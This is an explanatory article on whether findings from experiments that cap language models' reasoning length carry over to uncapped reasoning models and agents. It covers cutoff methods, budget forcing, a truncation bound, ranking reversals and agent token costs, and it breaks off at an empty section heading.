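# Do findings from reasoning-length-capped experiments transfer to unconstrained reasoning models?

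## What a reasoning cap is and what transfer means

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer, before answering. These models often do better when they can write more, but longer outputs also cost more to generate. Researchers therefore commonly set a length cap, a limit on how much text the model may generate for one answer, and draw their conclusions from how the model behaves under that cap. People who later use the model may let it write far more. Only some findings still hold under those conditions, and which ones do depends a good deal on how the researchers imposed the cap.

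Language models read and write in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. A model generates one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the question and everything it has written so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A special marker ends the chain of thought, and another ends the answer. OpenAI says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training, is called test-time compute and is usually measured in tokens.

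### Why experimenters limit length

The simplest reason to cap reasoning is to save money. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though the customer never sees them, and researchers who run a model on their own hardware use machine time to generate these tokens.

Long answers also take more computation per token than short ones. A model's attention mechanism compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so the hundredth token needs 99 comparisons and the ten-thousandth needs 9,999. A text of $n$ tokens needs $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons in total, which is about 8 million for 4,000 tokens and about 2 billion for 64,000, or 256 times the comparisons for 16 times the length. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length, so the total grows more slowly than the number of comparisons but still faster than the number of tokens. Training adds to the computation because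 the model has to attempt each problem several times. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) used eight attempts per problem, and it gives this steep growth in computation as the usual reason for capping length in training.

### Five kinds of limit

Under a silent cutoff, the software running the model stops it after a set number of tokens. The limit does not appear in the prompt, and the text breaks off, sometimes mid-sentence. OpenAI's service gives the status "incomplete" to a response that hits the output limit, which can happen before the model has produced any visible answer. Researchers then have to decide how to score the fragment. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, a 2026 study of methods for shortening reasoning, follows a common convention and counts a response as wrong if the model is still reasoning at the limit.

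The effect of a cap depends on how many answers it cuts off. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) defines the truncation rate, the share of answers that hit the cap before the model has finished, as $\rho(b) = \Pr(L > b)$, where $L$ is the length an answer would reach with no limit and $b$ is the cap. A run is full-length when this rate is close to zero. No fixed number of tokens guarantees that. When Zavidnyi and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B 64,000 tokens, it finished all its answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, but 45 percent of its answers on a programming benchmark still hit the limit. A generous cap also does not necessarily produce long answers. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raised the cap for another small model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on grade-school mathematics, the average answer grew from 290 tokens to 293.

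In a forced answer, the software counts reasoning tokens and, at the limit, inserts the marker that closes the chain of thought, so that the model answers with whatever it has. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes an implementation that rules out every token except that marker. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* documents a version that allows an overrun of up to 10 percent so that the model can finish its sentence. Some setups also insert a short explanation. The one used by the Qwen developers, which *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reproduces, is written in the model's voice and ends, "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." The model has no notice of the limit before then.

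The model reads a limit stated in the prompt before writing anything, but nothing stops it from exceeding that limit. Verma asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning to 256 tokens and got 433 on average; a request for 1,024 produced 735. An effort setting is similar, but it lets users request more or less reasoning without naming a cutoff, and the model learns in training how to respond to it. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", though not all of them on every model. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the chosen effort value becomes part of the prompt. NVIDIA calls its low-effort option a soft hint and warns that it does not limit the number of reasoning tokens. Developers can also train models to follow length requests more closely. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes LCPO, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to meet whatever length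 the user specifies.

A training cap limits the length of each attempt a model makes during training. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model makes several attempts, a program marks each one, and training makes text like the successful attempts more probable. In Zavidnyi and colleagues' standard setup, a correct finished answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong or unfinished one gets 0, however good the reasoning was before the cutoff. They also tried a length penalty that starts 512 tokens before the cap and falls from 0 to −1, and a variant that forces an answer from each unfinished attempt, allowing up to 120 more tokens. The prompt in these runs doesn't mention the limit, so the cap affects the model only through its rewards. The experimenter can lift the cap after training, but its effect may remain in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.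 Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization.

An agent is a model that works in steps, calling tools such as a command line and reading what they return. Its token budget covers all the steps in a task, and the agent may not be told about it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a set of cybersecurity tests in which an attempt ended when the agent found the solution, filled its context window (the most text the model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. *Setting limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that the software checks token limits each time it calls the model. When an agent reaches a limit on messages, the software scores whatever output exists at that point.

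A budget may also be visible to the agent. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown that Claude models receive as they work, so that they can wrap up in time. This budget is advisory, and a separate hard limit on each request enforces the cutoff. Anthropic also lets customers set a spending cap that pauses the agent with its files and conversation intact, and the work resumes if the customer raises the cap.

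Budgets for agents also differ in how tokens are counted. An agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, but Anthropic's countdown counts each piece of text only once. In Anthropic's worked example, a three-step task uses 19,000 tokens by this method and nearly 36,000 if everything sent and generated is counted. Two studies with the same nominal budget may therefore have set quite different limits on their agents.

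### Budget forcing, step by step

The forced answer is half of a technique called budget forcing, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in January 2025 with a model named s1. Several groups were then trying to reproduce the behaviour of OpenAI's o1, whose accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning, and Muennighoff's group looked for the simplest method. They trained an existing model on 1,000 examples of reasoning and controlled the length of its reasoning from outside the model. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a co-author's doctoral thesis, describes the procedure.

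To shorten the reasoning:

1. The program counts tokens from the start of the chain of thought.
2. If the count reaches the chosen maximum, the program appends the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by the words "Final Answer:".
3. The model continues from there and gives its best answer so far. A chain that ended earlier by itself stays as it was.

To prolong it:

1. The program watches for the moment when the model is about to produce the end-of-thinking marker.
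2. It suppresses the marker and can append the word "Wait" in its place.
3. The model carries on from "Wait", often by going back over its work. The program can repeat the trick a set number of times.

Shortening keeps an opening stretch of the reasoning the model would have written anyway, while prolonging adds text it would not have written on its own, so a run stretched with "Wait" is no substitute for a full-length run. Yang also reports that the gains from prolonging flatten out by about the sixth repetition, that too much suppression sends the model into repetitive loops, and that the context window limits how far a run can be extended. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most, perhaps all, of s1's rising curve to the shortening. On that reading, the curve mainly shows how much accuracy a model loses when interrupted, and it is weak evidence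 that reasoning beyond the natural end would help.

### What a limit does to the text before it

A silent cutoff leaves the text before it unchanged, and the reason lies in how models generate. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the output $o$ in reply to the question $q$:

$$p_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

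Each token $o_t$ depends on the question and on the tokens before it, $o_{<t}$. A silent cap doesn't change this dependence and only limits how many tokens are generated. The first thousand tokens of a chain cut at one thousand therefore come from the same distribution as the first thousand of a chain allowed to run to twenty thousand.

*S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, uses this by drawing one chain of thought per question and varying only where it cuts the chain. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), on small models bidding in auctions, has the model always pick its most probable next token, so that each shorter chain is the beginning of the longer one. Cutting a stored chain is safer than rerunning the model at each cap, because tiny rounding differences can make two supposedly identical runs diverge. Verma saw this happen at the 58th token in one pair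 of runs when only the number of prompts processed together had changed.

The guarantee does not cover behaviour that appears after the cut, such as the correction of an early mistake. Answers that finish under a cap are also not a fair sample of all answers, since they are the ones with short natural lengths. When an answer is forced, the reasoning before it is still an unaltered opening stretch, but the final answer follows an unfinished argument and an artificial closing marker. It can differ from the full-length answer because the model had less reasoning to draw on, or because the interruption itself disrupted the model. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* therefore treats forcing as a measurement tool and the unforced run as the one that matters for deployment.

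Stating a limit in the prompt adds an instruction $s$, so every factor becomes $p_\theta(o_t \mid q, s, o_{<t})$. The model may then approach the problem differently from its first token, with another method or fewer checks. Training under a cap changes $\theta$ and can alter the factors just as much. A researcher cannot recover the capped text in either case by trimming a full-length run. An agent's budget acts as a stated limit if the agent sees a countdown, and as a simple cutoff if it does not.

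*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studies how reasoning affects a model's reading of words like "some" and "or". It bases its claims about the effect of longer reasoning on caps alone, because in its experiments caps change only the number of reasoning tokens, whereas effort levels also change the prompt. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses both stated budgets and a method with no limit. That method draws five unconstrained answers to each question, ranks them by length and compares accuracy across the ranks. This keeps the prompt fixed, but an answer may be long because the model was already struggling.

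### Four things that may transfer

A finding transfers when it also holds in full-length runs. What that requires depends on what the finding asserts.

The finding may be a score. In Verma's experiment, Qwen3-8B solved 93.25 percent of the grade-school problems with a cap of 1,024 tokens and 93.18 percent with a cap of 4,096. The score at 1,024 tokens therefore carries over to the larger cap, but the model's 51.55 percent at 256 tokens does not.

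A ranking only shows which model or method scores higher, so it can stay the same when both scores change, but it can also reverse. In one comparison by Zavidnyi and colleagues, a model trained under a 4,000-token cap beat the version from before that training at 4,000 tokens but lost to it at 64,000.

A still weaker claim gives only the direction of an effect, meaning whether a change raises or lowers a quantity. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* makes a model's internal memory fade faster to shorten its reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, this reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning tokens by 7.3 percent under a cap of 16,384 tokens and by 10.4 percent under a cap of 34,000. The effect has the same direction under both caps, though its size differs somewhat. A very tight cap would hide the saving, because every chain would be cut off at the same length.

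A mechanism is an explanation of why a result occurs. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares ways of compressing a small model. With up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answers, one compressed version solved 39.0 percent of a set of mathematics problems and a rival solved 27.8 percent. With forced answers, the two were level at every budget from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The first version led because it finished more often, not because it was better at mathematics, so its lead would disappear if every chain finished. But if the rival's unfinished chains were endless loops, they would not finish under any cap, and the lead would persist.

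## Accuracy and rankings when answers are cut off

A model can score badly under a cap because it reasons badly or because the cap cuts it off before it finishes. Lifting the cap would fix only the second problem. An experimenter who records how many answers hit the cap can partly separate the two, and can sometimes work out how much lifting the cap could change the score.

### Splitting the score in two

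On a given set of questions, let $F(B)$ be the share of answers that finish within a cap of $B$ tokens, so that $F(B) = 1 - \rho(B)$, where $\rho(B)$ is the truncation rate. Let $A_f(B)$ be the accuracy among finished answers and $A_u(B)$ the accuracy among unfinished ones. The score under the cap is

$$S(B) = F(B)\,A_f(B) + \rho(B)\,A_u(B)$$

Under a silent cutoff that counts every unfinished answer as wrong, $A_u$ is zero and only the first term remains. With forced answers, $A_u$ is the accuracy of the answers the model gives when interrupted. The full-length score has the same form, but replaces $A_u$ with the model's accuracy on those unfinished answers when it has room to complete them.

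Take two invented models under a silent cutoff at 8,000 tokens.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers finished by 8,000 tokens | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy among those | 60% | 90% |
| Score at 8,000 tokens | 57% | 45% |
| Accuracy on the rest at full length | 20% | 70% |
| Full-length score | 58% | 80% |

X leads Y by 12 points with a cap of 8,000 tokens but trails by 22 without the cap. Lifting the cap adds 35 points to Y's score but only 1 to X's, because X had nearly finished by 8,000 tokens.

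An experimenter who stops at 8,000 tokens doesn't know the 20 and 70 percent in the fourth row. But neither figure can be below 0 or above 100 percent, which gives a bound:

$$S(B) \le S_{\text{full}} \le S(B) + \rho(B)$$

X's full-length accuracy will therefore be between 57 and 62 percent, and Y's between 45 and 95. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the capped results which model is better at full length. In general, the leading model is certain to stay ahead only if its lead is larger than the trailing model's truncation rate. X's lead of 12 points is smaller than Y's truncation rate of 50 percent.

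Comparing accuracy only among finished answers also distorts the results. Y would score 90 percent on this measure, compared with 80 percent at full length, because the questions it finishes quickly are easier for it.

### When the bound fails

The bound relies on the finished answers being the same with and without the cap. This is true of a silent cutoff, apart from random variation between runs, but not if the model is told about the limit. Suppose Y's prompt gives it a limit of 8,000 tokens, and Y skips its usual checks, finishes 90 percent of its answers and gets 55 percent of those right. Its score is 49.5 percent, and adding the 10 percent it left unfinished gives an upper limit of 59.5 percent. Y's score without the instruction is still 80 percent, which is above that limit because the calculation used answers Y produced without its usual checks.

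Training under a cap causes a similar problem because it changes the model's weights. If an experimenter tests such a model with a silent cutoff, the bound still applies to that model's score with more tokens, but not to the score of the model before that training or the model that uncapped training would have produced.

When the software forces an answer at the cap, the capped score is no longer a minimum for uncapped accuracy, because a model that answers correctly when interrupted might have switched to a wrong answer or never finished if left to continue. The compressed model in *ThinkBit* that solved 27.8 percent of the problems without forcing reached 41.4 percent when the software forced an answer after 16,000 tokens. The experimenter can restore the minimum by counting only the correct answers that finished unaided, $F(B)A_f(B)$. Adding the truncation rate gives the maximum.

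Results from a study on a different subject, *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026), test the decomposition. The study gave models lists of 2,000 short items, such as phrases expressing positive or negative sentiment, and asked which of two labels was more common. With a cap of 20,000 tokens and up to three attempts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced no valid answer in 33.7 percent of runs. It was right in 75.5 percent of the others, for an overall score of 50.0 percent. By the bound, its score with a larger cap should fall between 50.0 and 83.7 percent. At 100,000 tokens, the invalid share fell to 1.1 percent and the score rose to 73.3 percent, while accuracy among valid answers was nearly unchanged at 74.2 percent. A success rate of roughly 69 percent on the runs that had failed to produce an answer would account for the whole gain, so those runs were about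 as solvable as the rest.

The related model Qwen3.6-Plus, by contrast, always gives an answer because it has separate allowances for reasoning and for the answer. It used up its reasoning allowance in 14 percent of runs and was right in 56.4 percent of those, compared with 78.4 percent of the rest. Here $A_u$ is well above zero, and a silent cutoff would have lost those correct answers.

Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether the order of the items affects the answer, which it should not. At 20,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy on valid answers differed by 61.7 points between the best and worst orderings. At 100,000 tokens, the gap was 50.0 points. The direction of the effect and most of its size therefore transfer, even though the lower cap reduced the model's overall score by 23 points. Under the same 20,000-token cap, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave no valid answer in 88.9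 percent of runs, mostly because it ran out of tokens, leaving few answers to interpret. It ranked third of fifteen models by accuracy on valid answers (78.6 percent) but second to last by accuracy over all runs (9.3 percent).

### How much a score can move

Verma tested an unusually wide range of caps on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. The model was Qwen3-8B, apparently with its separate thinking mode off, so it wrote out its working as part of the answer. Only the cap changed between runs.

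| Cap in tokens | Score | Responses that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The score rises by 93 points with no change in the model, and nearly all of the rise comes between 128 and 512 tokens, where the truncation rate falls sharply. Under the bound, the score at 512 tokens could rise by at most 3.0 more points, and it rose by 1.1.

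The row for 256 tokens does not fit the simple version of the formula. Only 40.8 percent of responses finished, yet 51.55 percent were marked correct. Some responses must have stated the right answer and then run on into the limit, and the marking program gave them credit. Whether $A_u$ is zero under a silent cutoff therefore depends on how the program extracts answers. When Verma switched thinking on and kept the 256-token cap, every response was still in its chain of thought at the limit and the score was 8.4 percent, so a cap that suits a model in one mode may be useless in another.

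*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher test on harder problems. Qwen3-4B averaged 62.4 percent on four sets of competition mathematics under a cap of 8,192 tokens. With the cap lowered to 2,048, it hit the limit on 93.3 percent of problems and its average fell to 31.9 percent. Since so few responses finished, most of the correct answers must again have come from responses that hit the limit. On MATH-500, the easiest of the four sets, its score fell from 92.0 to 59.0 percent.

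The run that Zeng and colleagues call unconstrained had an 8,192-token limit, which probably cut off some answers too. The model averaged 7,683 tokens on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. With an average that close to the limit, a large share of answers must have reached it, so the model's 30 percent score on AIME may also be too low. The researchers also trained shorter-reasoning versions of the model that roughly matched its 62.4 percent score with a third of the tokens. That comparison is uncertain for the same reason, since some of the original model's errors may be unfinished answers.

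The size of cap needed depends on the test as well as the model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares eight models, all with a cap of 32,768 tokens. It reports that under 1 percent of answers hit the cap on MATH-500, so a larger one could hardly change the scores there. On AIME, the rate was 6.8 to 11.4 percent for the reasoning models and 0.3 to 6.8 percent for the others. Even a cap that most researchers would consider generous therefore puts reasoning models at a slight disadvantage when they are compared with non-reasoning models on AIME.

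Raising the cap sometimes still leaves a model's accuracy uncertain. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) attempted to reproduce an earlier result obtained with a 512-token budget and no reported truncation rate. At 600 tokens, a small model trained on a larger one's reasoning failed to finish 58 percent of a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems. At 4,096 tokens, it still failed to finish 22 percent. Its answers tended to be either short or very long, with 22 of the 50 ending within 750 tokens and 11 running past 4,000. These runs don't show whether the long answers would have ended correctly, ended incorrectly or looped endlessly. The model's uncapped accuracy on this sample therefore remains uncertain by up to 22 percentage points, and only a longer run could narrow that range.

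Truncation can hide much of a reduction in reasoning length, as a rerun of the method in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* under smaller caps illustrates. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the method cut a 9-billion-parameter model's average reasoning length by 3.1 percent under a cap of 4,096 tokens, 11.1 percent under 16,384 and 22.6 percent under 34,000. Under a cap of 1,024 tokens, which left between 78 and 100 percent of the unmodified models' responses unfinished, no version of the method changed the average length by more than 2.4 percent.

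### Is half a chain of thought worse than none?

In the results so far, a cap has hurt models only by cutting them off before they could answer. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) goes further and claims that an incomplete chain of thought misleads the model. The study tested four commercial models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. It first measured how many tokens each model used when unconstrained, then limited the model to 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of that amount on AIME problems. It also asked the models to answer with no reasoning.

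With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17 percent of the problems with reasoning and 53 percent without it. At 30 percent of its usual tokens, it solved 7 percent with reasoning and 47 percent without it. Gemini 3 Flash solved 17 percent with a tenth of its usual tokens and 67 percent without reasoning. Grok 4.1, by contrast, still solved 83 percent with a tenth of its usual tokens.

Su and colleagues suggest that a broken chain leaves the model in an inconsistent state, with premises it has set up but not used, and that it then invents an ending. The experiment does not establish this, because the paper does not make clear whether the software cut the text off or made the model answer from its unfinished reasoning. If it cut the text off, DeepSeek's 17 percent needs no special explanation, because a model with half its usual tokens will often fail to reach an answer, while a model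 that answers directly nearly always gives one. In that case, the decomposition predicts this pattern, with a low $F$ for the capped reasoning and a high $F$ for direct answers. The test was also small. The reported percentages fit a set of 30 problems, which would make the headline comparison 5 problems against 16.

Experiments that do force an answer mostly find the opposite. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B's reasoning at various points on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and recorded the option to which the model then assigned the highest probability. Accuracy rose from 50.4 percent without reasoning to 60.0 percent after 512 tokens, 70.8 after 2,048 and 76.6 after 8,192, compared with 76.8 when the model finished naturally. The content of the partial reasoning contributed to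 this accuracy, which fell by 17.8 points when they replaced the reasoning with the same length of reasoning from a different question.

*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found a similar curve on programming tasks. It forced models to stop reasoning at points from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000, and let them write their answer in the rest of a 32,000-token limit. Most models improved sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. Many did better with a forced stop than without one, because the chains that overflowed the limit had often fallen into loops and left no room for an answer. In a few combinations of model and task, more reasoning reduced accuracy.

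A partial chain of reasoning can thus be worse than none for some models and tasks, but Su and colleagues' figures are weak evidence that this happens often. Their result also concerns reasoning that was cut off, so it gives no reason to think that DeepSeek-V3.2 would do better by reasoning less when allowed to finish.

### Rankings that reverse

People often use test rankings to choose between models. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models under a range of output limits and found that the best model size and the best prompt style both changed with the limit. The study focused on users who need an answer quickly, and for them the capped ranking is the right one. It becomes a problem when someone applies it to models that have time to finish.

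Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tracked such reversals in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*. They collected 56,476 responses from four models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), using seven silent caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B led at 256 tokens with 62.4 percent, ahead of GPT-OSS 20B at 48.6. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS led with 92.3 percent, 12 points ahead of Qwen3 32B, and Llama 3.3 70B was no longer in the top two. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, led at 512 tokens with 21.2 percent. Llama 3.3 70B led at 1,024 tokens and was level with GPT-OSS at 4,096, at about 50 percent.

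The tight caps favoured models that write short answers. At 4,096 tokens, the largest budget in the study, Qwen3 32B, which writes a long chain of thought first, was still unfinished on 59.7 percent of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen's score could therefore rise by almost 60 points with a larger budget, so its rank on GPQA without a cap is essentially unknown. The GSM8K ranking is more certain. GPT-OSS led Qwen by 94.9 to 91.7 percent at 4,096 tokens, and all four models finished the same 1,264 of the 1,319 problems, so Qwen left at most 4.2 percent unfinished. Because that is slightly more than the 3.2-point gap, Qwen could still overtake GPT-OSS with a larger budget.

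Guedes de Souza and Panisson tried to remove the effect of truncation by comparing the models only on questions that all four had finished. GPT-OSS kept its lead on GSM8K and GPQA. On MATH-500 with a 4,096-token limit, GPT-OSS led over all questions with 71.0 percent, but Qwen led on the shared set with 86.7 percent. They conclude that GPT-OSS led over all questions because it finished more often. This comparison is fairer than scoring each model on whichever questions it finished, but it leaves out the problems on which at least one model reasoned for too long to finish. On GPQA the shared set contained 71 of the 198 questions, so the comparison leaves open which model would score highest on the other 127.

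The researchers also report a result that seems to contradict the idea of a bound. As the budget rose, answers to between 3.6 and 25.8 percent of questions, depending on the model and the test, went from right to wrong at least once. Truncation caused some of these reversals, but excluding all unfinished responses only lowered the rate for Llama 3 8B on GPQA from 25.8 to 19.1 percent. In 1,193 pairs of runs, a model finished both times but answered correctly under the smaller cap and wrongly under the larger one. The researchers take this as proof of overthinking, where extra reasoning leads a model away from a correct answer.

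The 1,193 pairs are better evidence that the answers were unstable than that longer reasoning did harm. Guedes de Souza and Panisson's prompts never mention the budget, and they set the software to pick the most probable token each time. A response that finishes within 512 tokens should therefore be identical under a cap of 4,096, and if it isn't, something other than the cap caused the difference. Small numerical differences between runs are a likely cause. They also sent some models' questions to several hosting companies, which may run the same model slightly differently. Longer reasoning does lower accuracy on some tasks, but showing this takes a different kind of experiment.

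In Zeng and colleagues' main comparison, a token limit stated in the prompt reversed the ranking of two models. To save money, they told the large commercial models to "Think for maximum 2048 tokens", while their own small models could use up to 8,192. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.4 percent on the four mathematics tests, below the 62.7 percent of a specially trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they reran Gemini with an allowance of 8,192 tokens, it scored 88.0 percent, and its AIME result rose from 10 to 80. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the reversal and argue for their models on cost instead.

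The bound cannot be used with the first Gemini result, because the instruction may have changed how the model worked. The MATH-500 results suggest that it did, since the model's score rose from 79.2 to 99.4 percent in the second run while its average response grew only 9 percent, from 1,274 to 1,385 tokens. The limit also affected models differently. Two of the other large models averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved nothing, which suggests that a hard cutoff stopped them too. Grok 4.1 Fast, given the same instruction, averaged 9,361. A table that lists these models side by side therefore partly ranks how they respond to the instruction. Zeng and colleagues conclude, partly from supplementary budget sweeps, that how far reasoning can shrink depends on the model and on how much step-by-step work the problem needs.

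### Comparing models at the same point in their reasoning

A prompt or an effort setting may improve a model's score under a tight cap in two ways. The model may reason more efficiently, so that it gets further in its first 500 tokens, or it may just stop earlier and so have an answer ready when the cap arrives. Only the first should still help at full length, by raising the score or at least letting the model reach the same score sooner.

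Carlon and colleagues designed their study to tell these apart. They ran questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro under both conditions and compared each question's two chains of thought at the same token position. A run that had already finished kept its own answer. For an unfinished run, the software closed the chain of thought and recorded the model's preferred option. They could then separately analyze the pairs in which neither run had finished, where stopping early has no effect.

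A prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning made Qwen3-14B's typical chain of thought 12 to 17 percent shorter. The size of the limit hardly mattered. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length on GPQA only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. At matched points in the reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary prompt, differing by between −0.9 and +2.0 percentage points with no consistent direction.

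Another prompt, which gave no number, instructed the model to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early. On MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7 to 63.5 percent. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers in time, as the share of questions with a complete and correct answer by that point rose from 18.2 to 31.9 percent. On questions where neither run had finished, accuracy was also 2.7 points higher with the new prompt, so the unfinished reasoning had improved a little too. By 2,048 tokens the overall advantage had fallen to 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from chance. Testing only at 512 tokens would therefore have shown a real effect that mostly disappears when the model has more tokens.

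The results were clearer for the effort settings of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Carlon and colleagues let each model finish at low or medium effort and cut off its high-effort reasoning at the same length. Lower effort was more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points in all eight combinations of model, test and setting. To find out why, they compared all runs at 512 tokens, where lower effort was still ahead by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Pairs in which only the low- or medium-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to these differences. Pairs in which both runs were still reasoning contributed −1.0 to 3.2 points, and none of the differences within those pairs was statistically clear.

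Lower effort was therefore more accurate under the cap mainly because those runs had finished. High effort could be more accurate when it ran to the end, so here too the ranking under a tight cap is a poor guide to the ranking at full length. The ranking at the cap also depends on the metric. The finished lower-effort runs were more often right, but their wrong answers tended to be very confident. They gave the correct option a probability below one in ten thousand in 20.9 to 36.0 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 to 11.7 percent for high-effort runs cut at the same length. On a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, the interrupted high-effort runs did better in all eight comparisons.

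These results cover two model families on multiple-choice questions, and the prompts and effort settings differ too much to compare. The method is more general because it requires only the stored chains of thought and a record of when each one ended.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about output limits began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper tested reasoning models on increasingly hard puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens. They did well with few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt included the solution method. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached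 that point, although they had tokens left. The Apple team interpreted this as a basic limit on what such models can do.

Alex Lawsen replied within days, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus listed as co-author. A Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every one. Eight disks take 255 moves, but 15 take 32,767, which cannot fit into 64,000 tokens even at two tokens per move. Lawsen pointed out that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short, and the marking program counted this as failure. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models produced one. He also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution.

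Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but its points about long move lists and impossible puzzles were sound. Those points did not explain every failure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that the models already failed at 8 disks, where the full list of moves fits easily. Writing a program to solve a famous puzzle is also different from carrying out the moves, since the solution appears in many textbooks.

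*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in July 2025, repeated two of the original experiments. Models were allowed to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the need for one very long answer, but they still struggled at around 8 disks. The original river crossing result did not hold. When the test included only puzzles that have a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs of travellers. The claimed collapse therefore came partly from a real weakness in those models, partly from the output limit and partly from a faulty test.

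In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The system used separate language model calls for each move and settled disagreements by voting. No single chain of thought had to contain the whole solution, so the length limit on each answer no longer restricted the size of the puzzle.

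## Agent capability under token budgets

An agent splits its work across many model calls, so it may be able to continue after one answer reaches its length limit. It has to stop when it uses up the token budget for the whole task, so an agent that fails may have lacked either the ability or the tokens to finish.

### How an agent uses up its tokens

Because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step, the total number of tokens it processes grows much faster than the conversation. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 steps the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, or 2.55 million. After 100 steps the total is 10.1 million.

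*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight models as they tried to fix 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question, and input made up most of the cost. An agent's most expensive attempt at a problem typically used twice as many tokens as its cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents more often viewed and edited the same files again.

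Agents use more tokens when they get stuck, so the attempts that use the most tokens are often the ones that were already going badly. Their poor results therefore don't show that a larger budget is useless. To measure a budget's effect, an experimenter has to compare what the same attempt had achieved at different token counts.

Some budgets discount reread text, because providers can cache it (store the computation from the previous step) and charge less for it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sets a budget of 5 million tokens but counts a cached token as a tenth of a new input token and an output token as two new input tokens. By this count, the 50-step run above uses 345,000 to 445,000 tokens instead of 2.55 million.

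The context window also limits how many tokens an agent can use. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the agent in this example fills it after 100 steps and a total of 10.1 million tokens, so it could not use the rest of a 50-million-token budget. Context compaction avoids this limit. When the conversation reaches a set length, the model summarizes the earlier steps, and the software replaces them with the summary so the agent can continue. If compaction starts at 130,000 tokens, the example agent reaches it after 65 steps and about 4.3 million tokens, and a 50-million-token budget allows more than ten such stretches. The summary may omit something the agent later needs.

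### Building a cumulative success curve

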